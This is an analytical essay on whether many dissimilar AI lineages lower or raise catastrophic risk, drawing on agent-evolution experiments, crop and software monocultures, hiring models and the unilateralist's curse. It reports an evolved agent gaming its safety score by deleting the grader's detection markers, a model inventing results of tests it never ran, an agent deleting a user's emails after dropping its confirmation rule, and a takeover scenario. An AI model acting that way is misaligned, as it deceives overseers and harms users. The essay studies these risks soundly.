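Teams of agents often outperform single agents in published tests, but the teams usually make more calls to the language model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same number of calls for improving their instructions. The team consisted of a planner that set goals, an executor that acted and a critic that suggested corrections. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded in 76.9% and the single agent in 75.4%, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.80$). The team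 also needed 1.8 times as many calls per task after the instructions had been improved. On a simulated shopping test, it scored somewhat worse than the single agent, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

The planner and critic contributed little. The planner's advice changed the executor's actions only 14% of the time. All three roles used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and any general rule the planner might have suggested could go directly into the executor's instructions.

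This counts against teams made of one model in several roles, and Singer and Garzino Demo had already warned that such teams are not enough. If a model knows nothing about some chemical reaction, a copy that plays the critic won't know about it either. They expect differences in training data and architecture to matter most. They are not quite consistent, though, since they also say that giving one model several personas can bring the benefits of diversity. Dylan and colleagues list using different models for different roles among the conditions they did not test.

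Together with the Core War results, this evidence suggests that using different models helps more than using more instances of the same model. Four copies of one model gained little, as did one model in three roles, whereas four different models found a wider range of solutions. Researchers can only build a team of different models if somebody has trained them, so they have a reason to want several lineages to exist.

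### How an archive differs from the world

All of these experiments took place under conditions that rival AI developers can't count on.

A failed agent in an archive does almost no harm. Of the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench, 49% could no longer edit code, and the program discarded them, losing only computing time. A developer can delete a failed model with just as little harm before release. After release, it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded or undo harm the model has already done.

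An archive-based search also tests each variant before anything depends on it. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit. Outside such an environment, the test itself may be dangerous. For example, testing a control program on an expensive robot could wreck the robot. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. They suggest a benchmark in which novelty search must find as many behaviours as possible without ever crashing into a wall. The robots in the maze experiments crashed constantly, which did no harm because they were simulated. But a system that behaves safely in simulation may not do so in the real world.

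Even a good test can go out of date. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, define the estimated risk of a product $A$ as

$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm that $A$ would do and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned by time $t$. A product counts as acceptably safe if $R_t(A)$ is no greater than some limit $\epsilon$. An open-ended system may pass this test with its current products and go on to make others that exceed the limit. The formula doesn't show that this will happen, because a new product can be both surprising and harmless. It does mean that a safety test of today's agents says little about their distant descendants.

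Sheth and colleagues give the example of an agent called OpenClaw, which had access to a user's email and was instructed to ask for confirmation. During a long task its working memory filled up, and the step that condensed older text dropped the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In a short test, the agent would probably have asked for confirmation every time.

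The third difference is that an archive is centrally controlled and AI development is not. A single program selects which agents to copy and gives them all the same test, and a worried researcher can stop every lineage at once. Rival developers each choose their own tests, and a developer that stops its own work doesn't stop anyone else's. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own methods of improvement, but in the main experiments, partly for safety, they didn't let agents change the rules for selection and testing. They still warn that such systems could evolve faster than people can check them.

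Because nobody manages AI development as a whole, nobody is responsible for preserving its weaker approaches. MAP-Elites keeps a slow robot as long as it is the best of its kind. A company with an unusual but inferior model may run out of money or start copying a competitor, and then its approach can no longer serve as a stepping stone to better ones. So a market with many developers may not preserve the diversity that made the archives useful.

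### Creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues see a general tension between creativity and control. In direct optimisation, the designer specifies the desired product, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets up incentives and sees what emerges, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a machine. The results can run against the incentives. For example, biological evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who invented contraceptives.

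Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that both want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they can share. The second society would probably make much slower progress, but the first might publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. They do not claim to know which arrangement is best. The evidence on whether people can steer open-ended processes is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest had no effect on it and did great damage to other wildlife.

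A world with many dissimilar AI lineages is closer to the first society. It would probably discover more methods for making AI safe and, for the same reasons, more methods that are dangerous.

### Discovery and survival

The benefit for discovery can plausibly carry over from archives to AI development, because one success among many attempts can be enough. If one lineage leads to a good safety method, developers of the others can adopt it, provided they hear about it and it works on their systems. There is some evidence that methods transfer. The software that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved around Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the SWE-bench score of a later model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19.0% to 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues moved the software evolved on Polyglot to other models, the scores rose by only about one point.

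Zhang and colleagues also tried to evolve a safety measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of software tests it had never run, so they scored agents on preventing this, with a maximum of 2. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 with a genuine but partial solution that included detecting the invented results and removing them. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 by deleting the markers that the scoring program used to detect invented results. Keeping only the top scorer would have meant losing the partial solution. The archive held both agents, but people had to read the code to tell which one had cheated.

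For survival, having several AI lineages could protect people against failures they can recover from, much as spare gaits protected the six-legged robot. If one company's systems all broke down, for instance, its customers could switch to another's. But having several lineages wouldn't protect people against a first failure that is irreversible. None of the archive experiments tested that situation, because a failed variant never harmed the others.

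The search results are therefore a better argument for diversity in research than for diversity among released systems. A laboratory could develop many different designs in isolation, publish the safety methods it found and release very few of the systems. But it might struggle to make its designs as varied as those of independent developers. Even the small mixed team in the Core War study used models from two companies.

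## Why are monocultures thought to be fragile, and when is that wrong?

The best-known examples of correlated failure in a monoculture come from farming and computing. But research on ecosystems, software and hiring has found cases where variety helped less than expected or made things worse.

### The corn blight of 1970

A corn plant has both male and female flowers, so companies producing hybrid seed have to stop some plants from pollinating themselves. For decades they paid workers to pull off the male flowers by hand. In the 1960s they widely adopted a cheaper method, breeding in a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm that stops a plant from producing pollen. Bauer estimates in *The Corn Blight Problem* that 85 to 90% of the corn American farmers grew in 1970 had this trait.

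The trait comes from a single gene, T-urf13. According to *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene*, corn with this gene is male-sterile and susceptible to certain fungal toxins. This susceptibility did little harm until Race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, began to produce such a toxin. In *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, Haridas, González and colleagues (2023) compared the DNA of strains from different places and found evidence that Race T arose only once, from a single genetic event.

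Race T spread through Florida and other southeastern states between February and June 1970, and the wind carried its spores north. By late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In July, forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels per acre, but the December estimate was 71.7. Bauer puts the loss at about 15% of the national crop, though drought caused some of it. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* gives a figure of 16%, worth about $8 billion today.

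American farmers were growing many hybrids, but the differences between them gave little protection if they all had the same gene. An earlier outbreak of another disease, yellow leaf blight, had hinted at this. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted lines of corn that were genetically identical except for the male-sterile trait. Only the lines with the trait were susceptible.

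The epidemic lasted one year. The fungus survived the winter, but yields in 1971 were the highest on record. Farmers in the worst-hit states planted more seed without the trait, which was still available because some of the crop had never had the trait. Bauer thinks the cool, dry summer mattered more than the change of seed.

Textbooks often blame breeders for the epidemic. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* argues that the breeders were mostly unlucky, since the trait was a real improvement and the emergence of the new fungus was unusual. That seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the case against uniformity. If nobody can predict which trait will turn out to be a weakness, breeders have a reason not to put the same one in nearly every plant.

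### Mixed rice fields in Yunnan

The blight shows what happened in one monoculture, but it had no comparison group. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice*, published in *Nature* in 2000, reports a field trial in Yunnan, China, that did have one. The trial studied rice blast, another fungal disease. Farmers there valued glutinous (sticky) rice but grew little of it because it was so susceptible to blast. They planted most of their fields with a more resistant hybrid.

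Youyong Zhu and an international team persuaded farmers to plant both kinds together, with four rows of hybrid rice between rows of glutinous rice. They did this in every rice field in five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and kept some single-variety plots for comparison. Glutinous rice in the mixed fields had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more. Berkelaar (2004) adds that the hybrid yielded as much per hectare as it did alone and that farmers had stopped using fungicide by the end of the trial.

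Several mechanisms may have contributed. Spores had further to travel between susceptible plants, so fewer arrived. The glutinous rice was taller than the hybrid, so its heads probably stayed drier when the two grew together. Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005), in *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, again found more than 90% less blast on glutinous rice, and 30 to 40% less on the hybrid. Preliminary results from the original trial also suggested that one or a few strains of the fungus dominated the single-variety fields, while no strain dominated the mixed ones.

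Not every mixture works this well. The original team found some combinations that didn't control blast, and Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023) call the effect of mixing on pests "highly variable and often unpredictable" in *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*. *Mix and manage* describes a wheat trial in which mixtures had less wheat blast on average but tended to have more symptoms of a second leaf disease. The Yunnan farmers succeeded with only two varieties because the two differed in their resistance to rice blast, the disease the farmers needed to control.

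### One operating system

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. They cite estimates that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and that its total market share exceeded 97%. They use the term "cascade failure" for the way worms such as Slammer and Nimda had recently spread from one Windows machine to the next, since the next machine was likely to run the same software.

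"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" distinguishes redundancy from diversification. A spare computer protects a hospital if the first one breaks down by chance, but if both run the same software, an attack that disables one can disable the other. Only a different kind of computer protects against that. The report also argues that splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company would achieve little, because it would create two monopolies and leave every customer with the same software. It proposes instead that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, and claims that this would remove the risk of monoculture. That seems too optimistic, because it would still be an emergency if half the computers in a country's hospitals failed on the same morning.

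An analyst quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* argued that attackers target whatever is popular, so they would write viruses for the alternatives once enough people used them. On this view, the weak point is the connection between machines. This objection to diversity has some force, but an attacker who has to find a separate flaw in each system has more work to do.

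A single supplier can also add some diversity to its own product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to worms. The technique loads parts of the system at unpredictable memory addresses that differ between copies, so an attack that relies on a fixed address will usually fail. Every customer still has the same operating system, so the copies still share any faults that don't depend on where the code sits in memory.

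The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came from a fault of that sort and involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and updates itself automatically. On 19 July it sent out an update that made the software try to read a twenty-first value from a list of twenty, which crashed Windows computers but left Mac and Linux computers running. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million machines by then. Many needed someone to restart them by hand and delete a file, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

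Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the outage was so disruptive because many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Overall market share would therefore have been a poor guide to the danger. A second supplier would have limited the damage, but so would sending the update to a few thousand machines first and waiting an hour.

Uniformity also has an advantage, since one repair can fix every copy. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw six months before the Slammer worm exploited it. The damage came from machines whose owners had not installed the patch. With ten operating systems in use, ten teams would have had to find and fix their own flaws.

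### Variety and instability in ecosystems

Ecologists once widely assumed that ecosystems with more species are more stable. In *Will a Large Complex System Be Stable?* (1972), Robert May showed that this does not follow from the mathematics. He imagined $n$ species living together in balance. After a small change in its population, each species would return to its usual number at a rate May set to 1 if the others did not affect it. But each species has a direct effect on any other with probability $C$, and the strengths of these effects are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $s$.

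For large $n$, May found that the ecosystem almost certainly returns to balance after a small disturbance if

$$s\sqrt{nC}<1$$

and almost certainly does not if the left-hand side is greater than 1. In words, the typical strength of an effect, multiplied by the square root of the number of species that affect each one, has to be smaller than the rate at which a species recovers by itself. Suppose $s$ is 0.3 and each species responds to a tenth of the others. With 100 species, the left-hand side is $0.3\times\sqrt{10}\approx 0.95$, so the ecosystem is stable. With 200 it is about 1.34, and a small disturbance grows. If each of the 200 species responds to only a twentieth of the others, the figure falls back to 0.95.

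Real ecosystems are not random, and their structure can keep them stable where a random ecosystem of the same size would be unstable. May's condition also covers only small disturbances, and the blight was a large one. Still, the condition is a good reason not to assume that variety itself creates stability, because adding species adds interactions, which can spread a disturbance. The rows of hybrid rice helped because they got in the way of the fungus. Many AI lineages constantly trading with, copying or attacking each other would be more like May's ecosystem than the rice field.

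### Independent programmers who made the same mistakes

Engineers have tried to get the benefits of variety by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. A computer can then run all the versions and use the majority answer, which helps if the teams make different mistakes. The calculations behind this method often assumed that the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

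Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and on two inputs eight of them failed. The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were harder than others, and several students made mistakes in the same places.

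Combining programs by different authors still made the software safer. An average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one input, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold. The same caution applies to AI models that learn from much the same text.

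### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

In the examples so far, monoculture does harm when something goes wrong. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can also do harm when everything works as intended.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The algorithm is somewhat more accurate than either firm. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

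Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time. Using one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, the Mallows model, a firm can expect a hire of this value:

| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
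| Firm ranks for itself | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each gets 1.239, slightly less than the 1.241 each would have got if neither had, because two separate rankings contain more information than one. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a strong candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas the second firm may notice her if they rank candidates separately.

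The loss in this example is tiny, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the algorithm would do better to keep its own ranking. Above it, both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan find a loss of about 4% in another example with two firms, and one of about 0.2% with three (0.551 instead of 0.552 per firm). Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect of this kind.

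Later work also suggests that the harm is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. One reason is that if every competitor relies on the same algorithm, a firm can profit by looking for good candidates the algorithm overlooks.

### One algorithm that averages many

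Besides warning about farming analogies, Hedden and Raghavan examine the case against monoculture more broadly. Raghavan also co-created the hiring model, so one of the critics helped start the debate.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection to monoculture, which is that it shuts some people out completely because anyone rejected by one firm will be rejected by every other firm using the same algorithm. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though monoculture changes which ten. Once the first firm has hired its top choice, the next firm will hire the second. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it would be different for something like film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor.

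They are also unconvinced by objections about effort and cheating. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, but when firms use different algorithms, a candidate can pick one firm and game its algorithm. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of ninety.

The objections they take seriously are about information. Many separate judgments contain more of it than one does, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Hedden and Raghavan point out, however, that a single algorithm could use all of it. They call this an ensemble monoculture, and they compared it with the alternatives in simulations with 1,000 candidates:

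- Under ordinary monoculture, all firms saw the same estimate of each candidate's value, with one random error in it.
- Under polyculture, each firm had its own estimate with its own error.
- In the ensemble monoculture, all firms saw the average of those separate estimates.

The ensemble led to the best hires, polyculture was a close second, and ordinary monoculture did noticeably worse. The ensemble did best because independent errors tend to cancel out when averaged. The error in each estimate had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the error in the average of 25 estimates had a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{25}=0.1$.

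That result depends on the errors being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider implausible for both people and algorithms. If half the variance of each error were common to all 25, the average would still have an error of about 0.36. Correlated errors would also remove much of polyculture's advantage, as they did among Knight and Leveson's programmers.

### Who tries the unpromising options?

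Hedden and Raghavan consider lack of exploration perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two restaurants, sharing a single record of past visits and always going to the one that has done better so far. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, they may all stop going and never find out that they were wrong. This is less likely if several groups keep separate records, because at least one group will probably keep going to the better restaurant.

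In simulations with 1,000 choices, the combined records were less likely to point to the wrong option when there were more separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that polyculture does better than monoculture in this setting if the process runs long enough. An archive helps a search for much the same reason.

They then simulated hiring, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds. Two firms couldn't hire the same person, so some firms had to try lower-ranked candidates even under monoculture. Polyculture still hired better people than ordinary monoculture did, and it let an observer identify the best candidates more accurately at the end. The ensemble, which pooled the firms' initial information, hired significantly better people than polyculture and did about as well at identifying the best.

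In practice, the gap may be smaller. Large platforms such as Netflix and Google deliberately show some people options that look second-best, to learn how good those options are. People also do some exploring on their own, because they ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an ensemble is always practical. To match the combined judgment of many hiring managers, a company would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. If one firm uses personality tests and another reads social media, a central designer may not find it worth paying for both.

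An ensemble is a monoculture for its users, but somebody still has to maintain the different algorithms it combines. Its users also share some points of failure. If the averaging software has a bug like CrowdStrike's, they all get the wrong answer together, however varied the algorithms are.

### Losses that can be made good

When people can recover their losses, it is reasonable to judge a system by its average results over many years. A uniform crop that yields more in most years may be worth an occasional bad year. American farmers had a record harvest the year after the blight, and the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled worked again once someone deleted the file. Similarly, a firm that hires the wrong person can usually hire someone else later.

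The average is a poor guide if a loss is permanent. A village that lives on a single crop can't make up for total failure with good harvests later, because the villagers may not survive until then. They would be wise to accept a lower yield every year in return for a smaller chance of losing everything, and planting several crops is a good way to do that. Some crop is then more likely to fail in any given year, but the others can feed the village.

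But if any new variety might be an invasive weed that would permanently ruin every field, the villagers might be safer with one thoroughly tested crop. Advanced AI would pose the same problem if a single failed system could do irreversible harm.

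## When does another lineage lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

The villagers' best choice depends on whether one failed crop would ruin them or only the failure of every crop would. A short calculation shows how much this matters for AI.

### One failure or five

Suppose there are $N$ lineages, and each has a chance $p$ of failing catastrophically. If they fail independently, each avoids failure with chance $1-p$, so all of them avoid it with chance $(1-p)^N$. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

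$$1-(1-p)^N$$

which grows with every added lineage. The chance that they all fail is $p^N$, which shrinks. So another lineage raises the risk if one failure is enough for disaster, and lowers it if all must fail.

We can imagine five lineages, each with a 10% chance of failure, a figure chosen only for illustration. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the existential risk from AI, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. They were estimating the risk from AI as a whole, not from a single lineage.

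| How the five lineages fail | At least one fails | At least three fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41.0% | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| Half the time they all share one fate | 25.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| They always share one fate | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the chance of at least one failure is the average of its values in two equally likely cases. In one, all five lineages have the same hidden flaw or all lack it, so there is a 10% chance that they fail together. In the other, they fail independently, so there is a 41.0% chance that at least one fails.

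Making the lineages more similar lowers the chance that at least one fails from 41% to 10%, but raises the chance that they all fail from 0.001% to 10%. The average number of failures is 0.5 in every row. Similarity only makes failures more likely to happen together, so its effect on risk depends on how much worse several failures are than one.

*Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems* (2013) addresses the same problem in banking. It assumes that $n$ bank failures cost society $n^s$, where $s$ is at least 1. With $s=2$, five failures at once cost 25 times as much as one. Applying the same formula to the table gives an expected harm of 0.7 if the lineages fail independently and 2.5 if they always fail together. But if the first failure is an irreversible disaster, the other four add no harm, and the expected harm is 0.41 for independent lineages and 0.10 for identical ones.

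A measure that makes each lineage safer can also make them more alike. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes a model by Wagner with two banks and two assets. If each bank splits its money equally between the assets, each is less likely to fail, but both hold the same portfolio and can fail together. AI developers could end up in a similar position if they all adopted the best available safety method. Suppose five lineages each had an independent 10% chance of failure, and the method cut that chance to 5% but made them all fail together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure would drop from 41% to 5%, but the chance of all five failing would rise from 0.001% to 5%.

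Correlation also limits how much protection extra lineages add. Suppose each lineage has a 10% chance of failing, and that half the time they all succeed or fail together and otherwise they fail independently. A second lineage then cuts the chance of total failure from 10% to 5.5%. A third cuts it only to 5.05%, and no number of further lineages can bring it below 5%, so nearly all the protection comes from the second. Meanwhile, the chance of at least one failure keeps rising, from 10% with one lineage to 14.5% with two and 25.5% with five. Real systems won't follow such a simple pattern, and how often they fail together has to be measured.

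### Which dangers need only one failure?

An engineered pathogen is the clearest case in which one AI system's failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one system helps a terrorist group build a pandemic virus, it makes little difference that four others refused. Those four might help scientists develop a vaccine, but they would have to do it faster than the virus spread.

Additional lineages can lower the risk of a takeover if their systems can resist it. Suppose a misaligned system tries to seize computers, money and weapons while most of the others stay loyal to their users. Disaster might then require a majority of lineages to fail, and the risk with five independent lineages would be 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single lineage.

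The number of lineages is only a rough guide to the risk, because the outcome depends on how much power each one has. If one of the five runs on 90% of the world's computing power, the others may be unable to stop it, which would bring the risk back to about 10%. The calculation also assumes that misaligned systems don't help each other and that people can tell which systems have failed.

The number of users can be a misleading guide to the risk from a flaw in shared infrastructure. An article in Small Wars Journal recalls that in 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet. That failure was in a single battery's identification system, whereas a fault in an AI model would recur at every site running the model. If many allied countries all use one model, they have a single lineage, and a second could serve as a backup. But five lineages are more dangerous than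 one if each controls a different essential service, such as electricity or payments, because the failure of any one could halt the others.

Nobody knows which of these dangers will matter most. Suppose someone thinks there is a chance $a$ that one failure is enough for disaster, and that otherwise all the lineages must fail. Two independent lineages are then safer than one if

$$a(2p-p^2)+(1-a)p^2<p$$

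which simplifies to $a<\tfrac{1}{2}$, whatever $p$ is. For five lineages to be safer than one, with $p$ at 10%, $a$ has to be below about 24%. Someone who puts $a$ at one in three should therefore prefer two lineages (a 7.0% risk) to one (10%), but one to five (13.7%). In this simple model, these thresholds stay the same if the lineages sometimes share a fate. Likeness only makes the gain or loss smaller.

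### Unequal developers

The calculation so far gives every lineage the same chance of failure, but some developers are more careful than others. Suppose four have a 5% chance and the fifth has a 30% chance, so the average is still 10%. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 43.0%. Removing the careless developer lowers that to 18.5%, while removing one of the careful ones lowers it only to 40.0%. So if one failure is enough, it matters much more which developers are in the field than how many there are. If all must fail, even the careless developer's lineage lowers the risk, since it might succeed when the others fail.

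The chance of failure could also rise with the number of developers if they race and spend less time on safety. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a scenario in which the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These figures are illustrative, and Gan assumed the 75% and fitted the model to it.

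A rise in $p$, each lineage's chance of failure, can cancel the benefit of extra lineages even when the overall outcome is bad only if every lineage fails. Suppose competition doubled $p$ from 10% to 20%, and five lineages succeeded or failed together half the time and independently otherwise. The chance that all five failed would be about 10%, the same as for one developer working without competition.

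The chance could also fall, because developers can learn from each other's safety research. But if one failure is enough, it would have to fall a lot to offset the added lineages. Five independent lineages would each need a risk of about 2.1% to be as safe together as a single lineage with a 10% risk.

### Drawing from an urn

A common argument for having very few projects compares building artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned, and each project is another draw. On this view, people should draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball carefully. If they draw an aligned system, they should use it for alignment research, which raises the share of aligned balls before anyone draws again.

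The argument assumes that one misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. Its supporters point out that humans are easy to kill and that a system might gain control by threatening a few important people. Engineered pandemics also seem easier to start than to stop. If attack is much easier than defence, an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not help much.

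Opponents reply that one good project could rescue the rest. It might publish a reliable alignment method, or produce such clear evidence of danger that every developer changed course. Each extra project would then add another chance of success. If five projects each had an independent 40% chance of solving alignment, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 92%. However, a company with a solution might keep it secret for commercial reasons, and its rivals might not bother to use it.

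Both sides could be right at different times. As long as AI failures are mostly recoverable, each additional project is a chance to learn something useful. Once a single system can design weapons that could end civilisation, the case for having few projects is much stronger.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who all want the best for the world can do harm by acting separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone, and who each act if they judge that it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic agent therefore decides for everyone, and may be too optimistic. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. The landowner Thomas Austin released some because he thought a few could do little harm,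 and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, the action has a true value $V^*$, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent estimates this value with a random error. If $F(x)$ is the chance that the error is no greater than $x$, the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one is

$$p=1-F(-V^*)$$

and the chance that at least one of $N$ agents does so is

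$$P=1-(1-p)^N=1-F(-V^*)^N$$

This is the earlier formula for at least one failure, except that a failure is now a mistaken judgment.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, at least one would do so about half the time, and with ten, 82% of the time. For AI, the action might be releasing the weights of a powerful model. If ten developers each have such a model and nine decide against release, the tenth can still make its model available to everyone.

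The same arithmetic makes good actions more likely. If the true value is +1, one agent would wrongly hold back about 16% of the time, but five would all hold back only about once in 10,000 cases. Many lineages have much the same advantage in discovery.

The curse differs from the urn argument because it comes from disagreement about a single action. If the agents pooled their information and agreed that the action was harmful, nobody would take it. But every draw from the urn is risky even if everyone pools their information and agrees on the odds.

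Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share their evidence, hold a vote or follow existing laws and institutions. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA to discuss its safety together, and the pause held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that agents who can't communicate could demand stronger evidence before acting. If an action's likely values are spread around zero as widely as the errors in estimating them, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1.

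*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* examines that last remedy. Suppose 15 scientists can each publish a paper that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and each has a 75% chance of judging it correctly. If each follows their own judgment, at least one will publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time.

A rational scientist would notice that her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, which suggests that the others think the paper is harmful. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, nobody can infer their views from their silence. The solution is that each scientist who favors publishing does so with a probability of about 15%. By the post's formulas, if the paper is harmful, somebody publishes it about 43% of the time, and if it is beneficial, it stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

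It is less clear how much the curse matters in practice. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the argument but notes that institutions often keep the damage small. For example, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new malaria drug does little harm, because later trials will probably reveal its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse is most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories.

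Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Many advances came from people who defied majority opinion, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this history as a reason to welcome unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them.

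History is a poor guide to irreversible disasters, because one that ended civilisation would leave nobody to record it. The unilateralist's curse therefore remains a good reason to require joint decisions about releasing dangerous systems.

Fear of other developers can raise the risk. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers who think their own systems are safer than a rival's have more reason to move first as the expected damage from a catastrophe grows. Several developers could each think their own systems are safer than the others', though at most one of them would be right.

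### How many people should hold power?

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, presents a model that combines rare successes with rare disasters. The model is about people and their values, and Forethought uses it to consider how many people should hold power after an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely rapid AI progress.

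The model starts with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly committed to the correct values, by which Forethought's author means the values they would endorse after careful reflection. "Rivals" want to use the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" care mainly about what happens nearby, so they leave distant galaxies to the other two groups. If there are $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals, the future achieves a fraction

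$$\frac{B}{B+R}$$

of its possible value. With no bodhisattva at all, it achieves nothing.

Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of which reduces the value to zero, perhaps by starting a wasteful race to seize space or triggering a physical process that destroys the universe. The table uses Forethought's example of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. Its destroyer rate of one per 100,000 is illustrative, chosen from Forethought's range of one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

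| Powerholders | Expected value without destroyers | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 0.002% |

Adding powerholders helps at first because the group might not yet include a bodhisattva. Once it probably does, each new person brings little benefit and might be a destroyer. With these numbers, the best group size is about 15,000. Forethought averages over its whole range of destroyer rates and puts the turning point at about $10^4$.

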